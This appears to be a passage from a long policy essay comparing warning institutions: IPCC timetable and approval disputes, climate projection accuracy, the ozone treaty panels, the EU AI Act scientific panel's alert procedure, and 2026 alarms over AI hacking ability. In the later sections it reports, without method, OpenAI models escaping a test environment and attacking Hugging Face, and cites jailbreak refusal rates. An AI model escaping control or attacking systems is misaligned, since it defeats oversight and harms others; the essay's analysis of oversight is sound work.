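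The seventh assessment is under way without an agreed timetable. Governments failed to settle one at six meetings in a row, the last in Addis Ababa in October 2026. Before this cycle, agreeing the dates was a formality. Antigua and Barbuda complained that governments do not normally negotiate the dates, according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*.

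The dispute is over whether all three main IPCC reports should be ready for the global stocktake, the Paris Agreement's review of collective progress, which ends at a climate summit in late 2028. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) reports that many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want the reports by then. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, arguing that a longer schedule would protect scientific rigour and let more countries take part in the reviews.

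*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four options that remained in October. The last main report would be delivered in September 2028 under the fastest option and in July 2029 under the slowest, a difference of ten months that governments have argued over for nearly three years. Under every option, only the report on climate science would be ready by the time the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, though the other two could still influence ministers at the summit.

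The case for more time has some merit, since the IPCC chose the authors only in August 2025 and ministries with few staff struggle to review thousands of pages quickly. But 40 IPCC authors from developing countries argued in a 2024 open letter that the reports could and must be ready in time. The countries that resist most strongly also include large producers of oil, gas and coal, which have an obvious interest in a stocktake without a new report on cutting emissions.

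Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa meeting reports that the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that governments needed to decide by the end of 2026 to allow publication in time for the stocktake. They met again online from 1 to 3 December and put off the decision until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. If Skea was right, publication will now miss the stocktake, and the countries that wanted a later date will get one without governments having agreed to it.

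The dispute also nearly left the IPCC without funding. Countries had objected to budgets that seemed to favour one timetable, and without an approved budget the secretariat is not allowed to spend even the money it has. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December meeting reports that governments agreed only a partial budget for 2027, which Skea called a "severe compromise". More than 30 African countries had warned that power cuts and poor connections would make an online meeting difficult for them, and according to a negotiator from Chad, fewer than ten managed to take part. Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) noted in March that the budget was already under pressure because the United States had withdrawn from the IPCC.

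Under the IPCC's principles, if governments cannot reach consensus on a procedural question, the rules of the World Meteorological Organization apply, and these allow a vote. Governments have kept seeking consensus instead, as WHO's committee on COVID-19 did. As a result, countries that could not have vetoed a finding in the chapters can veto the schedule.

### Testing fifty years of projections

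An assessment has no false-alarm ratio, but researchers can compare its projections with what happened. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) tested 17 projections of global temperature from models published since 1970. Fourteen came from individual papers and three from the IPCC's first three assessments.

A projection can fail for two reasons. The model may get the physics wrong, or its authors may guess wrongly how much carbon dioxide and other pollution people will emit. The paper therefore includes two tests. The first simply compares projected and observed warming. The second compares warming per unit of forcing, which is the change in Earth's energy balance that causes the warming, measured in watts per square metre:

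*implied sensitivity = 3.7 × change in temperature ÷ change in forcing*

The 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, so the result is roughly the warming expected by the time carbon dioxide has doubled. Suppose a model projected 0.6°C of warming from 1.2 units of forcing, but the world warmed by 0.4°C because forcing rose by only 0.8 units. The projection was 50% too high, but the implied sensitivity is 1.85°C in both cases, so the model had the physics right and the error came from the forcing.

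On the first test, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, four were too warm and three were too cool. On the second, 14 were consistent. All three IPCC projections passed both tests. Hausfather and colleagues left the IPCC's fourth assessment, from 2007, out of the main analysis because ten years of data was too little to judge it.

This is a good record for the physics, but a government planning sea defences needs the actual temperature, and 41% of the projections were inconsistent with observed temperatures. The test was also fairly lenient, because a projection counted as consistent unless its difference from observations was statistically significant. The 17 projections are not independent either, since three come from a single 1988 paper. Still, the errors went in both directions, which is hard to reconcile with the accusation that climate modellers exaggerate.

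### The argument that scientists understate

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argue that climate scientists tend to err by understating risks, which they call "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. They may also fear that critics will call them alarmist.

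Their evidence comes mainly from earlier comparisons of IPCC projections with observations. The IPCC's 2001 report projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer sea ice shrank much faster than the models had simulated. At the time, none of the IPCC's projections included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost would release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

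Brysse and colleagues concede that these studies cover only a few of scientists' many projections, and that the first assessment overestimated warming. The pattern could also have causes other than timidity. For example, models may lag behind a system that is speeding up.

Newer work weakens the argument for sea level as a whole. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* describes a comparison of the IPCC's mid-1990s projections with three decades of satellite data. The best estimate was a rise of 8 centimetres, and the sea rose by 9, according to heise online's *Climate change*. The estimate was close partly because errors cancelled out. The IPCC underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by 2 centimetres, so it must have overestimated the other contributions by about 1. The 1996 projection was also more accurate than the one published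 five years later, despite the additional research.

Regional projections show no general bias either. In *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, Camargo found that, after removing natural fluctuations, observations fell within the 90% range of the IPCC's fifth assessment across 96% of the ocean, which suggests that the stated uncertainty was, if anything, slightly too wide. The errors went both ways, though the projections tended to overestimate the part of the rise from added water.

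The most recent evidence of understatement comes from *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), a comparison of climate models with observations. Every model underpredicted how much Earth's energy imbalance grew between 2015 and 2024. The imbalance is the energy Earth absorbs minus the energy it sends back to space, so a larger one means the planet is accumulating heat faster.

A narrower version of the argument fits this evidence better. Projections of global temperature have been about right on average, while the clearest understatements involved processes that models handled badly or left out, such as the flow of ice sheets and the thawing of permafrost. In 2007 the IPCC projected between 18 and 59 centimetres of sea-level rise by the end of the century, excluding future rapid changes in the flow of ice. The IPCC stated the exclusion clearly, but readers could easily take 59 centimetres for the worst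 case. When experts leave a danger out of a projection because they can't quantify it, the published number is the same as if they had assumed the danger was zero.

The IPCC has since found a better way to report uncertainty about ice sheets. Its 2021 report gave a likely range for sea level rise and added that scientists did not understand ice sheets well enough to rule out a rise approaching two metres by 2100 if emissions were very high. Coastal planners can use that warning even though it gives no probability.

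### The glaciers that were to vanish by 2035

In its best-known mistake, the IPCC exaggerated how fast Himalayan glaciers would melt. A chapter of its 2007 report on impacts gave a very high likelihood that they would disappear by 2035 if warming continued, but glaciers of that size could not melt so quickly. The date came from a report by the environmental group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 magazine interview.

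Reviewers had questioned the passage before publication, but the authors did not address their comments properly. The IPCC acknowledged the error in January 2010, nearly three years after the report came out. The claim did not appear in the summary for policymakers, which gets far more scrutiny than any single page of a chapter.

The UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council's report of August 2010 judged the assessment process successful overall but found weaknesses. Review editors lacked the authority to make authors respond to comments. The IPCC had no policy on conflicts of interest, even for its chair. The impacts report gave high confidence to some statements that were vague or had little evidence.

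The IPCC adopted most of the recommendations. It created an executive committee, a conflict-of-interest policy and a protocol for correcting errors, and tightened its rules on sources outside scientific journals. IPCC (2011) records further decisions on reviews and approval sessions, made in Kampala that November. These reforms address the carelessness behind the glacier error. They do much less to prevent understatement, because reviewers can more easily check a claim on the page than notice one that cautious authors left out.

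Governments have since found it harder to agree on procedure. The IPCC is supposed to review its principles every five years. In March 2026, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that calls for a comprehensive review with no deadline had replaced suggestions for small improvements.

### Do governments dilute the findings?

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which looks like a serious threat to its independence. An oil exporter such as Saudi Arabia can edit a text about the effects of burning oil, and any government can hold up a sentence until others give way. The usual reply is that approval binds governments to the result, so no minister can later dismiss the summary as the opinion of a few scientists.

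Governments sometimes remove statements that the authors wanted to keep. In Brussels in April 2007, the draft summary expressed "very high confidence" that warming was already affecting natural systems around the world. China and Saudi Arabia objected, the authors protested, and the compromise kept the finding but dropped any statement of confidence.

Governments removed more in Berlin in 2014, when they approved the summary on reducing emissions. They took out charts that showed emissions for groups of countries by income, because such groupings might have affected negotiations over who should cut the most. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, estimated that they also deleted nearly three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject. He publicly questioned whether the approval process still worked. The deleted material remained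 in the full report, which far fewer people read.

These sessions are famous, so they may not be representative. Katharine Mach and colleagues (2016) compared successive drafts of the summaries from the fifth assessment and found that government review and approval generally made the text longer, often by adding explanations and examples. This is evidence against the idea that governments mainly shorten the summaries. But length is a poor measure of dilution, since deleting a single chart may matter more than adding a page of examples.

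The evidence on whether approval binds governments is also mixed. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C by consensus. Two months later, at a climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the same report. But in 2021 almost 200 countries recognised in the Glasgow Climate Pact that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 45% from 2010 levels by 2030, a figure that came from the approved summary. Governments can still ignore a summary they have approved, but approval gives negotiators agreed wording that is difficult to reopen.

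Approval seems to do limited damage to findings about the physical climate and more damage to any that suggest which countries are responsible. It is probably worth having if the aim is to give negotiators a common basis. It would be a bad way to issue a warning, because the country responsible for the danger would help write the warning.

### The ozone panels

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foams. The treaty connects expert assessment to legal obligations much more directly than anything in climate policy does.

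Article 6 requires the parties to assess the treaty's controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, on the basis of scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They must convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment. There are now three panels, which cover atmospheric science, the effects of ozone loss, and technology and economics. Governments can nominate experts and request particular studies, but they don't approve the panels' summaries line by line. The schedule is in the treaty, so a few governments can't delay it as they have delayed the IPCC's.

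The parties can then tighten the controls in two ways. An adjustment changes the amounts or dates for a chemical that the treaty already covers. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority can adopt it, subject to further conditions on the makeup of that majority. The adjustment binds every party about six months after official notification, without new ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In practice the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus, but a country that wants to block one knows that the others could outvote it.

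The technology panel includes people who work for chemical companies and their customers. They know which substitutes are ready and what they cost, but their employers may gain or lose from the panel's conclusions. FSOC's insurance expert raised a similar problem. The ozone treaty limits this conflict of interest by leaving the decision to governments and the atmospheric science to a different panel.

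### From a 50% cut to a ban in five years

In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. No assessment had predicted it, because the models lacked the chemical reactions on ice clouds that turned out to cause it. Scientists still disputed the cause when governments met in Montreal in September 1987, so the governments based their negotiations mainly on the older theory of slow global losses. They agreed that developed countries would halve their consumption of the main CFCs by mid-1998.

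Measurements from research aircraft over Antarctica, published just after the signing, strongly implicated chlorine from CFCs in the ozone loss there. In March 1988 an international panel led by NASA found that ozone was also declining over the populated northern latitudes. Within two weeks DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs.

The treaty's own panels reported in 1989. The scientists concluded that atmospheric chlorine would at least double over the following century even if every country complied with the 1987 controls. They also found that restoring the Antarctic ozone layer would require eliminating CFCs entirely, along with several chemicals that the treaty did not yet cover. The technology experts found that a cut of at least 95% in the main CFCs was feasible by 2000, which removed the best excuse for leaving the controls unchanged.

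| Decision | Limit on the main CFCs in developed countries | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, September 1987 | 50% cut by mid-1998 | January 1989 |
| London, June 1990 | Complete phase-out by 2000 | March 1991 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | Complete phase-out by 1996 | September 1993 |

The parties had a new assessment done in 1991 instead of waiting four years, and it found that ozone was also thinning at middle latitudes in spring and summer, when people spend more time outdoors. In February 1992 NASA warned that an ozone hole might soon open over the Arctic. The US Senate voted 96 to 0 for a faster phase-out, and President George H. W. Bush brought the American deadline forward to the end of 1995. The hole did not form that winter because the air warmed in time, but the warning was reasonable given the measurements then available. The Copenhagen meeting adopted the American deadline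 for all developed countries.

The ozone panels deserve only part of the credit for the phase-out of CFCs. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and some of them expected to profit from substitutes. Developing countries received an extra ten years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the change. Fossil fuels have far more producers and users, and the Paris Agreement lets each country set its own target, so a better-designed IPCC would not have produced the same result.

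The treaty's design seems to have saved time, though. The London adjustment took effect a little over eight months after the meeting. The parties also agreed there to phase out methyl chloroform, a solvent that the 1989 panel had identified as a threat to the ozone layer. It was not on the 1987 list, so phasing it out required an amendment. The amendment entered into force in August 1992, more than two years after the meeting, and only for the countries that had ratified it.

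## The EU scientific panel's power to issue alerts about AI models

The EU's scientific panel on AI can start work on a warning about a model whenever its members choose, whereas the ozone panels report by dates fixed in a treaty. This flexibility suits a technology that changes within months. But the EU panel has less influence over the response than the ozone panels do, because the European Commission can close an alert without giving the panel a reason.

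### Which models an alert can concern

An alert must concern a general-purpose AI model, one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally qualifies if its training took at least 10²³ operations (single calculations) and it can produce language, or images or video from text, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Passing or failing this rough test isn't decisive, because the legal criterion is "significant generality", which the guidelines leave undefined.

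Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The definition, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*, covers risks that are specific to high-impact capabilities, significantly affect the EU market and can spread at scale through the products built on a model. The market effect may come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission describes these as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day, or from others with an equivalent impact.

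As the European Commission's *Article 51* sets out, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes such capabilities once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the number:

*training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the threshold. Training it on 8 trillion tokens would take 9.6 × 10²⁴, just under it.

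Developers choose both numbers and book the computers before training starts. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that this is why a provider must notify the AI Office within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, even if training is still under way. Developers can also plan to stay below the threshold, much as banks trim their derivatives in December, although a smaller training run usually produces a weaker model.

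A bigger problem is that the threshold measures the computing used in training instead of ability. If a new method halves the computing needed, a model as capable as the invented one takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations and the presumption no longer covers it. The threshold's sensitivity therefore falls as methods improve. Its positive predictive value also falls as computing gets cheaper, because more unremarkable models pass 10²⁵. Lowering the threshold would improve its sensitivity but reduce its positive predictive value further. The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the consolidated text of July 2026 still contains the original figure. According to the Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, benchmarks of ability should also supplement the threshold.

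The European Commission's *Article 52* lets a provider whose model crosses the threshold argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The provider has to substantiate this argument, whereas the US Financial Stability Oversight Council had to justify its designation of MetLife.

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* lists criteria including the number of parameters, the training data, the amount of computation, benchmark results, the kinds of input and output a model handles, and its number of users. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive. Unlike the formula for global banks, the annex sets no weights or passing score, so designation requires judgment. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons,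 and the Commission must publish a list of the models in the class.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 51*). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. But providers of models with systemic risk must also manage risks that arise during development, which gives the Commission an argument for examining models before their release. If that argument fails, the panel could learn of a dangerous ability in an unreleased model and have no power to issue a formal alert about it.

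### From a suspicion to an alert

Members of the panel may decide to prepare an alert at any time, without a request from the AI Office. The European Commission's text of Article 90 requires the panel to have "reason to suspect" either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk.

Suspicion is a low standard of proof, and the first ground applies even to a model that nobody has classified as a systemic risk. The requirement that the risk be "concrete" and "identifiable" is harder to meet. A general worry that new models are getting harder to monitor would probably not qualify, because an alert has to be about a particular model.

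Article 52 also mentions designation only after an alert on the first ground, although the second ground concerns whether a model belongs in the class. This looks like untidy drafting, and it should make little practical difference because the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative.

An alert must give a contact point at the provider, the relevant facts, the panel's reasons and anything else the panel considers relevant, including information it has gathered itself. It does not have to estimate the probability of harm or recommend a response. Panel members can therefore write an alert quickly, but they may later struggle to show that it was justified.

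The vote is the main obstacle to issuing an alert. An alert needs 31 votes, a majority of all 60 members, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. If only 40 members take part, 78% of them must vote in favour. The European Commission justifies the majority rule in its implementing regulation by the possible consequences for the provider. The regulation also allows a silence procedure, under which members who don't object by a deadline normally count as agreeing. If the panel could use this procedure for alerts, absences would matter much less.

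The panel has no deadline. The AI Office's two weeks begin once it has a complete alert, but the regulation doesn't limit how often the Office can ask for more information or set a penalty for being late. The panel sends alerts through a secure channel and can correct or withdraw them afterwards.

### Getting evidence from a provider

The panel must go through the European Commission to demand documents from a company. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, it can make a reasoned request to the Commission, which may then ask the provider for the information. A rapporteur, the member who leads a task, must make the request with the support of at least a third of the panel, or 20 members. The request must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the panel is asking for no more than it needs.

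The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete request, weighing it against the provider's trade secrets. If it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate, it must tell the panel why. Even if it agrees, the regulation says only that it "may" prepare a decision for the Commission.

These rules make it harder for panel members to use their right to prepare alerts independently. Only a rapporteur can ask for information, and the Commission's services appoint the rapporteurs. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) says that the secretariat "may" appoint one for an alert after consulting the chair. A group of members that starts an alert on its own therefore has no guaranteed way to request the provider's documents.

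Access to what the provider sends is also restricted to the rapporteur and the contributors, normally two, who may read it only for a limited time. The Office can refuse them access if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality. With two contributors, at least 28 of the 31 members who have to vote for an alert would be relying on their colleagues' account of evidence they cannot see. The restriction reduces the chance of leaks, which could be dangerous if the documents describe how to misuse a model, but it could also make cautious scientists reluctant to vote for an alert.

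The panel may have to choose between a faster alert and stronger evidence. Suppose the Office takes its full two weeks over a request for information, the provider gets three weeks to answer, and the panel needs another two to draft the alert and vote. If the Office then takes two weeks to process the alert, the first official measure comes nine weeks after the request. An alert based on public evidence could save five of those weeks, but the Office might find it easier to dismiss.

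If at least three members ask, the chair may also have the secretariat organise a hearing with outside parties. The Commission must publish the participants and conclusions, so the panel could not use a hearing to investigate a provider discreetly.

### What the AI Office can do with an alert

After an alert, the AI Office must inform the AI Board before taking any measure. The Board represents the member states but has no veto. The Office may then hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting documents, which is usually the mildest measure.

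According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can also test the model after consulting the Board, either to check compliance when documents are not enough or to investigate systemic risks, "in particular following a qualified alert". The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means, and can appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation. The Office can investigate systemic risks only in models classed as posing them. For any other model, it would have to rely on the compliance ground or have the Commission designate the model first.

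The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to require a provider to comply with certain obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A recall is more drastic, but the article requires only that it be "necessary and appropriate". If a provider offers commitments, the Commission may make them binding and end the matter.

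Providers that refuse to cooperate risk fines of up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million.

The Commission can decline to act at every stage.

| Decision | When the Commission may decline | Must it give the panel reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a rapporteur for an alert | At its discretion | No stated duty |
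| Ask a provider for information on the panel's behalf | If the request is unnecessary or disproportionate, and apparently even if it isn't | Yes, if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate |
| Show the rapporteur the provider's answers | If it foresees a security or confidentiality risk | No stated duty |
| Open any measure after an alert | At its discretion, by closing the alert | No stated duty |
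| Evaluate the model | At its discretion | No stated duty |
| Require measures | At its discretion | No stated duty |
| Designate the model | At its discretion | No stated duty |
| Fine the provider | At its discretion | No stated duty |

The Office thus has to explain why it won't request a document, but not why it won't act on an alert that most of the panel supports. In this respect, an alert is weaker than a recommendation from the European Systemic Risk Board, whose recipients must either act or explain why they haven't.

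The text in Springlex (2024) gives providers the procedural rights set out in an earlier EU regulation on product safety checks. That regulation requires authorities to state the exact grounds for a measure and normally to give the company at least ten working days to respond before they impose it, though they can skip the hearing in an emergency. These rights are a sensible safeguard against false alarms, but the experts have no equivalent protection against the Commission ignoring a sound alert.

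### The first six months

The panel took almost a year to set up. The European Commission opened applications on 16 June 2025 and closed them on 14 September (*Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025). It announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026, ten months after the rules for general-purpose models began to apply (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew.

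Candidates for the panel needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, a record of scientific influence, and expertise in at least one listed area, such as model evaluation, cyberattacks or the measurement of computing power. At least four-fifths of the members had to be nationals of an EU country, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. The European Commission's list of members includes 49 who meet this requirement, one more than the minimum, with at least one from every EU country. Most members work in academia. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair.

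The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The responsible unit had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A week earlier, news had broken that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. By October the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

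The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, did not weaken the powers behind an alert, as the Commission's consolidated text shows no changes to Articles 51, 52 and 91 to 93. Its delays mainly concern high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, whose rules now apply from December 2027 and August 2028, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) concerns new procedures under which the Commission will also police AI systems, so the AI Office may have more to do. Another limitation is that general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 don't have to comply until August 2027.

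The panel does not appear to have issued any alerts. The Commission's notices up to 25 November mention none. However, the duty to publish the panel's work covers opinions, recommendations and the conclusions of hearings, and does not mention alerts, so the Office could in principle receive an alert and close it without the public finding out.

On 9 October, about 11 weeks after news of the Hugging Face attack, the panel held a special meeting on models escaping human control. It did not contribute its questions for OpenAI and Anthropic until then. The European Commission reported that at their second regular meeting, on 23 November, members were still defining the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control.

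It would be unfair to call the lack of an alert a missed event, because the Commission already knew about the attack and started asking questions on its own, just as WHO's Director-General can declare an emergency without waiting for a committee. The attack may well have given the panel reason to suspect a concrete risk, but an alert would be more valuable if the Commission had overlooked a danger or was reluctant to confront a provider. The panel hasn't yet faced either situation in public.

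### How independent is the panel?

The Commission selects the members, appoints the chair and vice-chair on the panel's recommendation, and decides whose terms to renew. It can dismiss members who break the rules on independence or confidentiality, and the call for applications says it can also dismiss those "no longer capable of contributing effectively". An expert who hopes for a second term therefore has some reason not to annoy the Commission. But the Commission chose the panel through an open call and for a fixed term, so unlike WHO, it cannot pick new experts for each case. The Act also forbids members to take instructions from anyone.

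National governments also influenced the selection. Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, criticised them for pressing the Commission to accept national quotas. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, doubted that every small country had a suitable specialist and feared a panel of generalists. The quotas reserve up to 30 of the 60 seats, one for each eligible country, but the Commission may leave a seat unfilled if no qualified candidate applies, and the panel has no member from Liechtenstein, for example. Quotas may make an alert easier to defend before the AI Board, since nearly every government on the Board has a national on the panel.

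Zenner wanted the panel to include people who had tested advanced models while working outside the leading companies, and the Commission seems to have listened. The members include Marius Hobbhahn and Adam Gleave, who each co-founded a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. People with this experience often have ties to industry, because they need access to models. Zenner considers such ties acceptable if enough members have none and the panel is impartial as a group.

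That view is reasonable for a vote among 60 people, where one biased member has little influence, but less convincing when only a team of three sees a provider's documents. The Commission must consider conflicts of interest when it appoints such teams. Candidates had to declare jobs, consultancy and research funding from the previous five years, and any significant current investments. The regulation bars a contract with an AI provider only if it could affect a member's independence, whereas the call for applications barred any such contract. The stricter rule is easier to enforce but would exclude more of the people Zenner wanted.

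The pay rules favour the Commission's priorities. Rapporteurs and contributors receive a fee for tasks the AI Office requests, but members who prepare an alert on their own initiative work unpaid. Nobody can therefore accuse them of raising an alarm for the money, but an alert takes many hours of work, and experts with university jobs may put it off.

Nobody can edit or block an alert that has 31 votes, so the panel's freedom to speak to the AI Office is fairly secure. Its control over its own procedures is less secure, because a secretariat run by the Commission must agree to its rules. The Commission says it controls access to documents to protect trade secrets. The Commission's discretion over alerts is also well justified, because the Commission, unlike the panel, has to answer in court for measures against a company.

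But the Commission also promotes the use of AI in Europe and has committed itself to applying the Act in an "innovation friendly" way. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and Uuk reports that the US government opposes international regulation of AI. These pressures are a reason to want the Commission's decisions made public, though they don't show that it would ignore a justified alert. According to an open letter that Uuk summarises, the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the Commission may lack the means to check a company's denial.

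The regulation does not require anyone to publish votes or minority opinions, and members must keep confidential what they learn on the panel. WHO disclosed how its mpox committee had split in 2022, but the Commission would not have to disclose a split on the AI panel. If 30 of the panel's 60 members voted to issue an alert about a model, the alert would fail and the vote could remain secret.

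## How warnings about AI capabilities travelled in 2026

The EU's scientific panel had issued no known alert by late November 2026, but others raised several alarms about AI models that year. Most came from the companies that had built the models. Government testers, an independent evaluator and public authorities then confirmed the alarms, questioned them or simply received them.

### Who can raise an alarm

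Two international bodies assess AI roughly as the IPCC assesses the climate, but governments do not approve their text line by line. One produces the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and its writers control the text, although government nominees comment on drafts. The first full report came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The writers also published two short updates in late 2025 because yearly reports were falling behind the field. Even so, the second report came out two months before the first of the alarms described here.

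The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The United States, where the leading developers are based, voted against their appointment. The panel writes an annual summary meant to inform policy without prescribing it. It does not test models itself and has no procedure for issuing urgent warnings about a particular model.

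The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AISI depends on developers to give it access to their models, and no British law obliges them to do so or to act on the results. METR, a non-profit organisation in California that evaluates advanced AI, also negotiates its access with each company.

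Developers have their own warning system, based on capability thresholds. A company defines a level of ability in advance and commits to stricter measures when a model reaches it. OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Companies can act on these thresholds within hours because they control the evidence, the training and the release, but they can also rewrite the thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, November 2026).

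| Source of the alarm | What it produces | Where its evidence comes from | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Assessments and short updates | Mostly published research | Nothing |
| UN scientific panel | Annual summary | Mostly published research | Nothing |
| AISI | Test results | Models that developers lend it | Nothing |
| METR | Estimates and reviews | Access that developers grant | Nothing |
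| Developer's threshold | Rating of the company's own model | The company's own tests | The company's conduct, while it keeps the policy |

None of these bodies has the European Commission's power to demand documents or restrict a model. The White House has relied on promises. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the heads of leading technology companies signed an agreement at the White House in September 2026 to police themselves, and Donald Trump called it "morally binding".

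### Hacking ability

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because of its skill at hacking. The company gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

AISI also tested the model and reported a success rate of 73% on expert-level security tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute had also built a simulated company network, and estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete the 32 steps required to take it over. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Ten attempts are too few to show how reliably it can take over the network, since three successes are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

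The alarm seems to have been justified. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. The restriction on models of this class lasted 63 days, until Anthropic launched one for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026).

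Outsiders cannot calculate the decision delay for Mythos Preview because Anthropic decided when to test it, what result would count as alarming and when to tell the public.

OpenAI's alarm is easier to judge because the company had published its criterion. Under the framework, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if it meets either of two conditions:

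- without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and develop ways to exploit them;
- given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra, was its first model at this level. It based the rating on automated tests and expert assessments. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, also found a sharp increase. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34.

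Before the formal rating, OpenAI judged that Astra might reach the threshold and delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. It had also paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, although Astra was not involved. Acting before the rating was sensible, since a precaution is justified at a lower probability of danger than a public designation is.

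OpenAI can still release a model it rates "Critical", but the rating requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI itself decides whether those safeguards are good enough. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, such as automatic monitoring, have to catch the remaining 8.5%. If OpenAI misjudges its safeguards, that could matter more than an error in the rating.

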